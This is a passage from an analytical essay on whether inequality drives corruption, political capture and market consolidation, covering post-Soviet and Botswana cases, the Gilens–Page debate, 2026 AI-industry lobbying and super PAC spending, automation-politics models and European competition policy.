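| Kazakhstan | 0.292 (2021) | 38 | Sweden | 0.293 (2023) | 80 |

The six former Soviet republics average 34, and the countries paired with them average 76. Slovenia was also communist, as part of Yugoslavia, so a communist past doesn't guarantee a low score.

The former Soviet republics are probably less equal than the table suggests, because their surveys tend to measure household spending, while surveys in the other six countries measure income. Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram estimate that measuring income gives a Gini coefficient about 0.04 higher. That would put the six republics between 0.28 and 0.33, still well below the 0.42 of the United States. Azerbaijan's figure is too old to rely on.

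Household surveys also miss many of the very rich. The World Inequality Database, which corrects surveys with tax records and national accounts, puts Ukraine's Gini coefficient at about 0.43. Uslaner quotes a former prime minister of Kazakhstan, who said that a small group was getting "really rich" while the rest of society stayed "really poor". His description is hard to reconcile with a coefficient of 0.29.

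Another possible reply is that today's corruption dates from the 1990s, when these countries were very unequal. Russia's Gini coefficient was 0.46 in 1996 (FRED, *GINI Index for the Russian Federation*), and Ukraine's was 0.39 in 1995 (FRED, *GINI Index for Ukraine*). Uslaner says that inequality and corruption both rose in virtually every country that left communism. This is some evidence that inequality contributes to corruption, though these countries were also selling off state industries and rebuilding their legal systems. The inequality of the 1990s can't explain why officials were already taking bribes in the Soviet Union.

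Corruption was common in the Soviet Union even though private fortunes on today's scale were impossible there. This refutes the claim that corruption occurs only where incomes or private wealth are very unequal, and makes the Soviet case a stronger counterexample than present-day Ukraine or Kazakhstan.

### Unequal and fairly clean

Botswana's Gini coefficient of 0.549 is one of the five highest in the World Bank figures listed in *The Rich in Moldova Are Poor, Too* (Fomin, 2026). Its corruption score is 58, better than Spain's 55, Italy's and Poland's 53, and Greece's 50, although those four countries all have Gini coefficients below 0.35. Singapore scores 84, behind only Denmark and Finland, and Hong Kong scores 76, level with Australia and Ireland.

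Uslaner treats these three places as exceptions to his inequality trap. All three set up strong anti-corruption commissions, but he doesn't think the commissions explain much. Nigeria has had many, and most Nigerians think they contribute to corruption.

He points instead to things the three had in common. They were small, which made officials easier to monitor, and relatively wealthy, which made reform cheaper. They taught children about honesty in primary school and urged adults to report crimes. They also spent money on ordinary people's welfare, so fewer people needed a corrupt patron.

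Perhaps most important, in his view, their governments were under threat. White-ruled South Africa and Rhodesia surrounded Botswana, and Singapore and Hong Kong faced radical unions that China supported. The leaders needed public support and foreign investment, and corruption discouraged both.

This explanation is plausible, but three cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered. Moldova is small and under pressure from Russia, yet it scores only 42. Botswana has few people but is about the size of France.

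Uslaner's account also weakens Singapore and Hong Kong as counterexamples to the claim that inequality causes corruption. He thinks their welfare programmes curbed corruption by reducing inequality. Botswana is a better counterexample because it is still extremely unequal.

Uslaner says Singapore and Hong Kong reduced corruption without democracy. Transparency International warns that such reforms usually come from the top, and that leaders can reverse them overnight because nobody independent is watching. Its index covers only domestic corruption in the public sector, so a financial centre can score well while its banks and lawyers launder money that officials stole elsewhere.

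Despite these doubts, Botswana is enough to disprove the claim that inequality always brings corruption. But exceptions alone can't show whether inequality makes corruption more likely.

Fomin lists the 15 most equal countries in the World Bank's data, and Transparency International scores 14 of them for corruption, with higher scores meaning less corruption. Their average score is 52, compared with 41 for the five most unequal countries. The difference is in the direction premise 3 predicts, but there are many counterexamples, since the equal countries' scores range from Syria's 15 to Norway's 81. The comparison is also crude because it doesn't account for how rich the countries are.

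### How equal, corrupt countries can hide a link

Exceptions can also mislead in the other direction. If many of them belong to one group, they can make a real link disappear from the overall figures. Here are four invented countries, with corruption on a scale where higher means more corrupt:

| Country | Group | Gini | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | formerly socialist | 0.25 | 6 |
| B | formerly socialist | 0.30 | 7 |
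| C | never socialist | 0.35 | 3 |
| D | never socialist | 0.45 | 5 |

B is more unequal and more corrupt than A, and D is more unequal and more corrupt than C. Within each group, corruption rises by two points for every 0.1 increase in the Gini coefficient. Across all four countries, however, the correlation between inequality and corruption is −0.43, and a line fitted to the data falls by about 0.9 points for every 0.1 increase, so inequality would appear to reduce corruption if the groups were ignored.

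This pattern, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because the formerly socialist countries are both more equal and more corrupt, for reasons unrelated to the link between inequality and corruption within each group. At any given level of inequality, they are five points more corrupt than the other countries. Including a variable for socialist history in the regression separates the two effects and gives the true slope.

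Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram's data contain a milder version of this pattern, so their estimate of the link between inequality and corruption grew from 0.06 to 0.23 when they controlled for socialist legal origin.

The 26 countries with socialist legal origins had an average Gini coefficient of 0.29, compared with 0.41 for the other 103. They were also more corrupt. At the same income and inequality, they scored 0.72 standard deviations worse on corruption than the others.

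You and Khagram then looked at each group separately, again controlling for income. A rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient was associated with a score 0.17 points worse on the Control of Corruption index among the socialist-origin countries and 0.22 points worse among the others, and both results were statistically significant. On the Corruption Perceptions Index, the link held within the socialist-origin group but was not significant among the 78 other countries with scores.

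For the socialist countries, You and Khagram mostly matched inequality from the communist years with corruption from afterwards, when incomes had become much more unequal. Some of these countries may look like exceptions only because the two measurements come from different eras. Controlling for socialist origin is a reasonable correction for this too, but it means the 0.72 isn't a pure measure of how corrupt socialism was.

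The variable also lumps together everything that formerly socialist countries share, including one-party rule, shortages and the turmoil of the 1990s. It can show that something about these countries other than inequality raised corruption, but it can't identify which factor did.

### Were socialist countries really equal?

One reply to the Soviet example, made by Henderson and colleagues, is that official incomes hid large differences in what people could get. Top officials received scarce goods sooner and often more cheaply than everyone else, and used their connections to do favours for one another. Two people who each earned 200 roubles a month might live very differently if one of them could buy meat, a car and a good flat without waiting. Henderson and colleagues conclude that socialism concealed about as much inequality as surveys found in Ukraine, Russia and Kyrgyzstan after it ended.

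They are right that the official figures are poor. But they think better data don't exist, so they rely on individuals' recollections and typical examples, which leaves the size of the hidden inequality very uncertain.

As a rough calculation, if the 1% of people with the highest official incomes received all the privileges, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.29 to 0.41 would require privileges worth about a fifth of the population's official income, or some 21 times the average income for each privileged person. Privileges worth five times the average income would raise the coefficient only to about 0.32. Russia's coefficient was 0.41 in 2005 and Ukraine's was 0.29, so the claim that socialism hid as much inequality as these countries had later could imply very large privileges or almost none.

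Privileges also went to people below the top. A badly paid shop assistant had something to trade, and Ledeneva thinks blat somewhat narrowed the gap between insiders and outsiders. People without useful contacts complained, with reason, that blat was unfair, but it isn't clear whether counting it would make Soviet society look more or less unequal.

A more basic problem is that the reply can make the claim impossible to refute. If "inequality" includes the ability to get ahead through bribes or connections, every corrupt country is unequal by definition. Hlasny comes close to this definition when he suggests that such an ability may be a hidden dimension of inequality in Arab countries, where surveys find only moderate inequality but corruption is high. Egypt, for example, has a Gini coefficient of 0.285 and a corruption score of 30. Defining inequality this way may well capture how unfair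 life there feels, but it can't provide evidence that inequality causes corruption, because corruption is already part of the definition.

Researchers could test whether hidden inequality explains corruption by measuring access without counting bribes. For instance, they could compare how long Party members and other people waited for a flat in different Soviet republics, then check whether bribery was more common where the gap was wider. If it was, hidden inequality would be a real explanation.

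Even that result would give little support to premise 3, which concerns people who grow rich from owning capital and then use their money to influence officials. Soviet privilege came from holding office, which brought access to goods and sometimes money, so the causation mostly ran the other way. The result would better fit the model of Glaeser and colleagues, in which inequality of power corrupts judges.

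### Discretion over scarce goods

The Soviet example suggests another cause of corruption. However equal incomes are, an official can sell favours if people want something that is scarce at its official price, the official can choose who gets it, and nobody checks the choice.

It can happen in a market economy, too. During the Second World War the United States controlled the price of petrol and rationed it. Henderson and colleagues note that members of Congress and senior officials could get as much as they wanted at the low price, while most people couldn't get enough to drive to another city. The same conditions produced this privilege, though it wasn't bribery. Ledeneva points out that the 2008 financial crisis left Russian businesses queuing for state bailouts.

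Ledeneva also describes how favours changed when Russia became a market economy. Blat had helped ordinary people cope with shortages, whereas the networks around Vladimir Putin work through kickbacks, which reward insiders and shut out competitors. Officials had discretion in both periods, but the benefits that many small gatekeepers had shared under equality went mostly to a few powerful people under inequality. Hlasny and Kalinowski find that state-led economies have low inequality but widely varying levels of corruption, which also suggests that something other than inequality affects corruption.

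If discretion is the main cause, taking it away should reduce corruption even when inequality stays the same. Georgia's reforms after 2003 are a fair test, because bribery fell sharply while the richest 1% kept almost the same share of wealth.

A large government need not give its officials much discretion. Denmark and Finland have big governments and the two best scores on the index. You and Khagram suggest that the kind of regulation and discretion may matter more than the amount. Officials have little chance to take bribes over a pension that everyone receives at 65, but a committee that allocates flats has many. This may be why Uslaner recommends universal benefits, above all free schooling, as the way out of corruption. Such benefits reduce both inequality and discretion, so if corruption fell, it would be unclear which reduction was responsible.

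Inequality and official discretion can also combine to produce larger bribes. Suppose an inspector can approve only one of several building projects. If all the builders are small, the best bribe on offer might be £1,000, but if one is a billionaire, it might be £100,000. If the law instead requires the inspector to approve every plan that meets the building code, neither bribe is worth paying. On this view, inequality contributes to corruption only where officials have discretion, which would explain why some unequal countries have fairly little corruption.

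It is harder to take discretion away from a legislature, because making laws means choosing between interests. Elections, courts and the press can hold legislators to account for those choices but can't remove the need to make them. Discretion is therefore a strong alternative to inequality as an explanation for everyday bribery, but in legislative capture it may be what allows concentrated wealth to influence the law.

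## Does concentrated wealth buy legislation?

Lawmakers have to choose between competing interests, and some of those interests will pay to influence the choice. In rich countries most ways of doing this are legal, so the evidence on bribery and perceived corruption covers little of it.

### How money can reach a law

A legislator can meet only a few of the people who ask, and donors get more than their share of the meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, and told a random subset of the offices that these members were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often in the offices that were told.

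Campaign money can change who wins, reward politicians who already agree with the donor, or frighten those who don't. In the United States, people can give only limited amounts directly to a candidate, but super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The threat of spending may be enough, since a senator who has watched a super PAC spend millions against a colleague might quietly drop a bill.

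Lobbyists also supply information. Legislators have few staff and vote on hundreds of subjects, and a drug company's lobbyist can explain how a patent rule works and hand over a draft amendment. The information may be accurate and still tilt the result in the company's favor, because patients rarely pay anyone to explain their side.

Jobs after public office are another channel of influence. An official who hopes to work for an industry has a reason not to offend it, and a firm that hires former officials gets their contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so their clients had been paying partly for the connection.

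Money can also influence which proposals get a vote. This kind of influence is the hardest to study, because a bill that never reaches the floor leaves no voting record.

These channels favour whoever has money to spend, which is often a firm rather than a rich person. A company owned mostly by pension funds can lobby as hard as one owned by a billionaire. Evidence that business gets the laws it wants therefore supports premise 3 only if personal fortunes add to business influence.

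### Whose opinions predict policy

The most famous test of whether American policy follows the preferences of the rich is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it.

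The table shows how strongly each group's preferences predicted adoption, first alone and then with all three in the same model. A larger number means a stronger link.

| Group | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When the other groups were neutral, a policy change that 20% of the elite favoured had an 18% chance of passing, and one that 80% favoured had a 45% chance. The chance stayed at about 30% regardless of how many average citizens favoured the change. Business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups.

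Newspapers and television shows took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy. But people at the 90th percentile earned only about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, which a couple who both teach in public schools can earn. Gilens and Page argue that the truly wealthy hold views similar to this group's but have more influence, so the study should understate the power of the wealthy. Critics doubt that the views are similar enough. The data don't directly measure what billionaires want.

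### Can the data tell the rich from the middle?

The opinions of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. When two groups' opinions are this similar, it is hard to tell which group the government is responding to.

Bashir (2015) tested how badly this affects the method by running it on simulated data in which average citizens had a true influence of about 0.4, roughly half that of the elite. In more than 20% of his trials, the method still estimated that they had essentially none. By his calculation, Gilens and Page's result is about two and a half times as likely if average citizens have almost no influence as if they have half as much as the elite. That is some evidence for the original conclusion, but much less than the table suggests. Gilens has replied that the criticism is misplaced.

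Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win* found that the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90% of proposals. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the two groups would disagree on fewer than 100, and the rich would win at most about six more of those than the middle class.

Middle-income people may get the policies they want only because the affluent want them too, so agreement between the two groups doesn't prove that the middle has influence. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to the political scientist Peter Enns, Gilens called this sort of representation a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy" and argued that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the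 data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004.

Twenty policies could still matter a great deal. Gilens and Page note that the groups disagree on issues including taxes, trade and the regulation of companies, and premise 4 depends on those three.

### A statistical illusion

Before pooling everything in one model, Gilens tried to find out whom the government follows by looking only at proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows that this method can produce Simpson's paradox, which also hides the link between inequality and corruption when researchers ignore which countries were socialist.

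Here are four invented proposals:

| Proposal | Who likes it more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the rich | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | the rich | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | the poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | the poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

B has 20 points more support than A among both rich and poor, and its chance of passing is ten points higher. D differs from C in the same way. Within each pair, the government responds equally to rich and poor. But in a single linear fit to all four proposals, the chance of passing rises by six points for every ten points of support among the rich and falls slightly as support among the poor rises. The fit makes the poor seem to have no influence because the proposals that the rich like more start with a better chance of passing.

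With Gilens's method, Enns also finds that the government ignored Democrats and independents for two decades, which is hard to believe. The corrected method removes the paradox, but that doesn't show that the poor have influence. In simulations where policy followed only the rich, the corrected method still found that policy responded to the poor, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Enns concludes that we can't tell from these data which income group the government follows.

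Enns's correction also doesn't explain why proposals that the rich like more start with a better chance of being adopted. The influence of money is one possible reason. Enns doubts that this head start helps the people surveyed, because some of the proposals were unpopular with rich and poor alike. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. He suggests that billionaires or the largest corporations may sometimes get their way against the wishes of the other 90% of the population.

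The evidence on interest groups has held up better. When Enns compared the public as a whole with organised groups, the public scored 3.11, business groups 2.37 and mass-membership groups 1.11. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. Both sides of the dispute therefore find that business groups have substantial influence, but they disagree about whether ordinary people do too.

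This probably understates business influence, since pollsters ask about prominent issues. Few surveys ask about one industry's depreciation schedule, and a law changing it is easier to buy because few voters are watching.

### Europe and the rest of the world

The evidence suggests that governments' bias toward the rich is not largest in the United States. If campaign money caused that bias, it should be largest there, because campaigns are expensive and private donors pay for most of them.

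*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Policy reflected the views of the rich better than those of the poor in about two thirds of comparisons, and the views of the poor better in 12%. In comparisons of the rich with the middle, the figures were about 60% and 10%. But the bias toward the rich was larger in studies of other rich democracies than in studies of the United States, and no larger on economic issues than on others. One of the studies found almost the same pattern in Denmark, where incomes are much more equal and money plays a smaller role in politics.

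The results also depended heavily on the statistical model. The predicted chance of finding that policy followed the rich and went against the poor was 59% when researchers put several income groups in one model, but 8% when they gave each group its own. The groups' opinions are so similar that policy could rarely follow one and oppose the other, so the 59% probably results largely from the method.

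*Rich Have a Slight Edge*, a more recent study, examined about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries over nearly forty years. It also found that governments were more likely to carry out proposals the rich supported than those the poor supported.

Something other than donations may explain why a bias toward richer people appears everywhere. Richer people follow politics more closely, so they may ask for changes that governments already think are sensible, and they are more likely to vote. These advantages come with income and education, and don't obviously increase when a few people's fortunes grow.

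Cole (2018), in *Poor and powerless*, tested whether economic inequality produces political inequality, using data on up to 136 countries between 1981 and 2011. Country experts had rated the political power of the rich on a five-point scale, from a virtual monopoly to no more power than the poor. Higher income inequality was associated with more unequal political power and with weaker civil liberties for the poor relative to the rich. The result held when Cole used instrumental variables to isolate the effect of inequality, and it held in both democracies and dictatorships. The effects were often strongest in rich democracies.

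This fits Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram's finding that inequality does more harm in democracies. It is also some of the best evidence for premise 3, since it covers political power and not just bribes. The main weakness is that the experts may assume the rich are powerful wherever incomes are unequal. Corruption scores may have the same kind of bias. An instrumental variable doesn't solve this, because anything that makes a country more unequal also affects what the experts assume.

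Some theories predict the opposite effect. When incomes are unequal, most voters would gain from redistribution, so politicians might compete to offer it, and elites who fear a revolt might give up some power. Cole cites a study of municipalities in 19th-century Colombia in which a few families had less of a hold on political office where land ownership became more unequal. His own results count against these theories as a general rule.

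### Why is there so little money in politics?

Firms spend far less on politics than one would expect if money bought laws worth billions, as Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In the 2000 elections, for instance, defence contractors and people connected to them gave about $10 million, while the government awarded some $134 billion in defence contracts.

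Ansolabehere and his co-authors also reviewed about forty studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote. In three quarters of the cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. They found that most campaign money came from individuals, usually in small amounts, and concluded that political giving is mostly a form of consumption rather than an investment meant to bring a return.

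Later work on share prices supports the same conclusion. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, compared firms that had donated to candidates who narrowly won with firms that had donated to candidates who narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Backing the winner did not make a firm more valuable on average.

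Lobbying may work better than donating, and American firms spend more on it. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied every energy bill in the 2007–2008 Congress. Lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a bill became law, yet it earned an average return of over 130%. The return can be high because a law can be worth far more to a firm than the lobbying costs. If $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of a $1 billion benefit by 0.23 percentage points, the expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%.

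Kang's estimate comes from a model of how firms choose their spending, so it is less certain than an experimental result. If it's right, lobbying is a good investment for a firm but decides few laws, which is not what people usually mean by capture.

Low spending doesn't prove that money has little influence, either. Politicians may give in to a donor's threat before the donor has to carry it out. Each firm in an industry also has a reason to let the others pay, since a favourable law benefits them all. And an industry doesn't need to buy the support of a legislator who already shares its outlook.

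### The AI industry's spending

The AI industry is a useful current case because its owners are among the people whose wealth has grown fastest and governments are now writing its rules.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in Washington in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The best figures for 2026 cover a different group, 11 large technology companies and their trade associations. They spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying from January to June, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). That total covers everything they lobbied on, including child safety and antitrust, so it isn't directly comparable with the $130 million.

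In the second quarter, six of the companies together paid 324 lobbyists, roughly one for every 1.7 members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, links the spending to favours such as Mark Zuckerberg's seat on a White House council on AI, but doesn't show that the lobbying led to the appointment. Presidents also appoint people like Zuckerberg because they run the companies that the council discusses.

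AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light AI regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

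Their largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending for and against him at $21.3 million. Stan's figures are a little higher, at about $15 million for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him. The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a friendlier politician.

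After that, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

The cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million on the election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the next morning, and the side that crypto and AI money backed had lost nine of them. Four more competitive races were still too close to call.

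Most of the money that crypto groups spent on the losing side went into one race. They spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, from winning a Senate seat in Ohio. Brown had lost his previous seat in 2024, after the industry spent heavily against him, but this time he won.

The nine defeats are weaker evidence than they seem that money can't buy elections. In all nine, a Democrat beat a Republican, so a single national swing could explain every one of them. Super PACs also spent on races that were already close, and nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the money. A candidate who lost by two points might have lost by six without it.

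Groups funded by the crypto and AI industries got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, according to White's *Election results*. But these groups often back candidates who are almost certain to win. That may buy gratitude and future meetings, but it also makes their record look better, so the record doesn't show that their money changed any result.

Election results also don't show whether the donors got the legislation they were trying to buy. A super PAC could lose most of its races and still get the bill it wants if enough members of Congress fear being its next target. White thinks the Ohio result has weakened that fear. A better test would compare members' votes on AI and crypto bills before and after the industries spent money in their districts, allowing for what the members already believed.

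The $250 million was also small by the donors' standards, at about 0.01% of the $2.6 trillion that the richest 0.1% of American households gained in a year. They could afford to spend far more if they thought it would work.

### When politics decides how much to automate

The five-step argument starts with automation, and politics comes later. Some economists have modelled the reverse, asking how much automation a government would choose if it served capital owners, workers or the average voter.

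*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) assumes that the state serves capital owners and that workers may revolt. If a revolt succeeds, the owners lose everything. Workers have more reason to revolt when wages are low and there is a lot to seize from the owners, so the chance that the owners survive rises with the ratio of wages to capital income.

For example, suppose an economy has 10 workers and 5 machines, which are equally good at every task, and spends the same amount on each task. Suppose also that the owners' chance of survival is a tenth of the ratio of total wages to capital income.

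| Who decides | Tasks automated | Output | Wages | Capital income | Chance owners survive | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market | 33% | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Owners who ignore revolt | 68% | 11.6 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Owners who fear revolt | 14% | 13.5 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 64% | 1.2 |

Firms automate tasks until machines and workers cost the same, which gives the highest output. Machine owners as a group would like to automate more tasks than that. Output would fall, but each machine would earn more because more tasks would compete for the same number of machines.

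The threat of revolt reverses this. The owners' expected income is their capital income multiplied by their chance of keeping it, and that chance is total wages divided by ten times capital income. Capital income cancels out, leaving a tenth of total wages. So the state chooses the level of automation that maximizes total wages, which is lower than the market would choose.

The state can also prevent a revolt by taxing income to fund public services that rebels would lose, or by using force. The taxes needed rise with automation because workers need more compensation, whereas force costs a fixed share of output. As machines accumulate, the owners come to prefer force, unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is weak. A state that has chosen force automates even more than the 68% in the table, because automation no longer makes a revolt more likely. In an extension that starts with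 a democracy, capital accumulation eventually gives owners a reason to support a coup.

Governments have tried each policy. Elizabeth I reportedly refused to support the inventor of a knitting machine because it would put her subjects out of work. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state used force. In the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, the authorities compensated the miners.

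The model can't support premise 3 because it assumes that the owners already control the state. In the model, that control means the state may slow automation down or speed it up, depending on how safe the owners feel. It also treats the owners as a single group, but a robot maker and a landlord want different laws, and much lobbying consists of firms trying to gain at each other's expense.

*Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) models a vote on how much to automate. How much automation a household wants depends on whether it lives mainly on wages or on capital. In the example above, a household with no capital would choose 14% and one with only capital would choose 68%. Since wealth is more concentrated than wages, the typical voter lives mostly on wages, so a democracy automates less than the market would. If votes were proportional to wealth, voters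 might choose more automation than the market would.

More concentrated wealth moves automation further below the market level in a democracy, because the typical voter owns a smaller share of the machines, and further above it under a government of the rich. Automation and inequality can therefore reinforce each other if the rich control policy, whereas inequality produces resistance to automation if voters control it. Which of these happens depends on how far wealth buys political power, which the studies of public opinion have not settled.

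Balcázar (2025), in *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation*, models political power as something firms and workers compete for. Firms divide their resources between machines and political influence, and workers divide their effort between work and politics. In the simplest version, each side's share of output equals its share of the political effort, so if firms put in six units and workers four, workers get 40% of output. Firms start with more, so they put in more. But when machines take over workers' tasks, work pays less, so workers give up less by turning to politics and put more effort into it. This can reduce inequality while lowering output.

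Something similar may have happened in November 2026. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night that most of the Republicans backed by AI money lost.

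## Does political influence produce consolidated markets?

A law can favour a firm without reducing the number of its rivals. If farmers win a subsidy that every farm receives, each farmer is richer but there are as many farms as before. Premise 4, that capture lets markets consolidate, therefore depends on laws that remove competitors or keep new ones out.

### Laws that thin out a market

Weakening merger control is the most direct way for political influence to consolidate markets. Most rich countries have a regulator that can try to stop a merger if it would leave buyers with too little choice. When legislators cut the regulator's budget, or judges demand more proof of harm, firms can buy rivals that they would otherwise have to outcompete.

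Compliance costs can have a similar effect. Suppose a rule makes every food company spend £1 million a year on record-keeping. That is 20% of sales for a company that sells £5 million a year, but only 0.2% for one that sells £500 million. The small company may close or sell itself to the large one, which therefore has a reason to support the rule. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues in the Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* that American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis worked this way, because big banks could afford compliance departments. But small American banks had been disappearing since the 1980s, so the reforms explain at most part of the decline.

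Licences keep entrants out if the state issues only a few, and subsidies concentrate a market if only the largest firms qualify. Patents give inventors a temporary monopoly, and longer patent terms delay competition. In a Project Syndicate essay, Kurz writes that leading technology firms often get far more market power from patents than legislators intended, partly by issuing regular updates and buying competitors.

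Political influence can also keep a market fragmented. Many American states restrict carmakers from selling directly to the public, which protects thousands of independent dealers. Small firms can be effective lobbyists because every legislator's district has some. Premise 4 therefore holds only if large firms win these political contests more often than coalitions of small ones do.

### How Europe overtook the United States

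In the late 1990s, American markets were generally more competitive than European ones. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018) argue in *How European Markets Became Free* that most European markets are now at least as competitive, and trace the change to how governments designed their regulators.

Between 1999 and 2016, the time needed to start a business fell from 53 days to four in France and rose from four days to six in the United States. Until 2011, three companies dominated the French mobile phone market, and a smartphone plan cost €45 to €65 a month. Then a fourth company, Free, got a 4G licence and offered unlimited calls for €20. The other three matched that price within six months. In about three years, French communication prices went from 15% above American ones to 25% below.

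Meanwhile, American enforcement weakened. Gutiérrez and Philippon count only ten cases since 1990 in which the Department of Justice accused a firm of abusing a dominant position, and only one since 2000. The Federal Trade Commission seems to have stopped challenging mergers that leave at least five competitors. Four large airline mergers went through between 2008 and 2014. Deep-discount airlines have about a third of the European market but less than a tenth of the American one.

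To test whether rules affect prices, Gutiérrez and Philippon used an OECD index of how much regulation restricts competition in each industry. Four years after a European industry's score improved from 2 to 1.5, its markup (price relative to labour cost) had fallen by about 6.5% relative to the same industry in America, or closer to 4% when they allow for changes that affected all industries in the same year. Comparing the same industry on both continents is a sensible way to remove the effect of new technology, which was available in both places.

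They explain why Europe changed with a model in which two politicians design a regulator. A French politician would like a French regulator to listen to French politicians. But if France and Germany share a regulator, he fears German influence over it more than he values his own, and the German politician feels the same way about French influence. They therefore agree on a regulator that neither can control. In 2019, the European Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom despite strong pressure from Germany and France, and all the other member states supported the decision.

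Firms should gain less from lobbying a regulator that is hard to influence, and they do lobby less in Brussels. In the United States, a firm with 10% higher sales than another spends about 6% more on lobbying, compared with about 1.5% more in the European Union.

This is good evidence that insulating regulators from politics keeps markets open, which is half of premise 4, but weaker evidence that political influence consolidated American markets. Gutiérrez and Philippon suggest that a surge in lobbying during the 2000s helped the two economies diverge, but they largely leave the American case to future research. The OECD score for the United States hardly changed after the late 1990s, so new barriers to entry can't explain much, and weaker merger control is a more likely explanation.

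Merger control can also weaken without anyone buying a politician. Kurz blames the economist Aaron Director and the legal scholar Robert Bork, who argued in the late 1970s that antitrust law exists only to get consumers the best current price. A generation of judges accepted the idea. American federal judges serve for life and don't need campaign money, so this looks more like cultural capture, or simply persuasion, than bought influence.

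### Do unequal countries have less competitive rules?

For the five-step argument to hold, the influence must also come from unequal wealth. The European case doesn't show this, since governments there opened their markets because they distrusted one another. *Political Capitalism* (Krieger and Meierrieks, 2015), which covers 100 countries from 1971 to 2010, comes closer to testing it.

The study rated each economy's freedom from 0 to 10, using the parts of a Canadian think tank's index that cover courts and property rights, foreign trade, and the regulation of credit, labour and business. Past income inequality helped predict lower economic freedom, but past freedom didn't help predict inequality.

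A ten-point rise in the Gini coefficient (on a 100-point scale) was associated with a score about 0.3 points lower five years later. Because scores persist, the effect would build up to roughly 0.45 to 0.8 points, a third to a half of the typical spread between observations.

Inequality had no detectable effect on economic freedom in strict autocracies, and its effect grew as countries became more democratic. Democracies had freer economies than autocracies at Gini coefficients below 40, but less free economies at coefficients above 55, as in Brazil, South Africa and Botswana. Krieger and Meierrieks explain that democratic politicians need money and votes, so a rich elite has more ways to influence them than to influence a dictator, who can tax or seize what he wants. Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram give a similar explanation for why inequality raises corruption more in democracies.

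The difference between democracies and autocracies is statistically weak, however. It barely met the loosest conventional threshold for significance in one version of the calculation and missed it in the other. The index also doesn't count firms, so a tariff or credit restriction lowers the score whether or not the market becomes more concentrated. The study didn't directly observe elites influencing policy. Poor voters in an unequal democracy might demand price controls and strict job protection, which would lower the score just as much as rules written to benefit incumbent firms.

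### From size to influence

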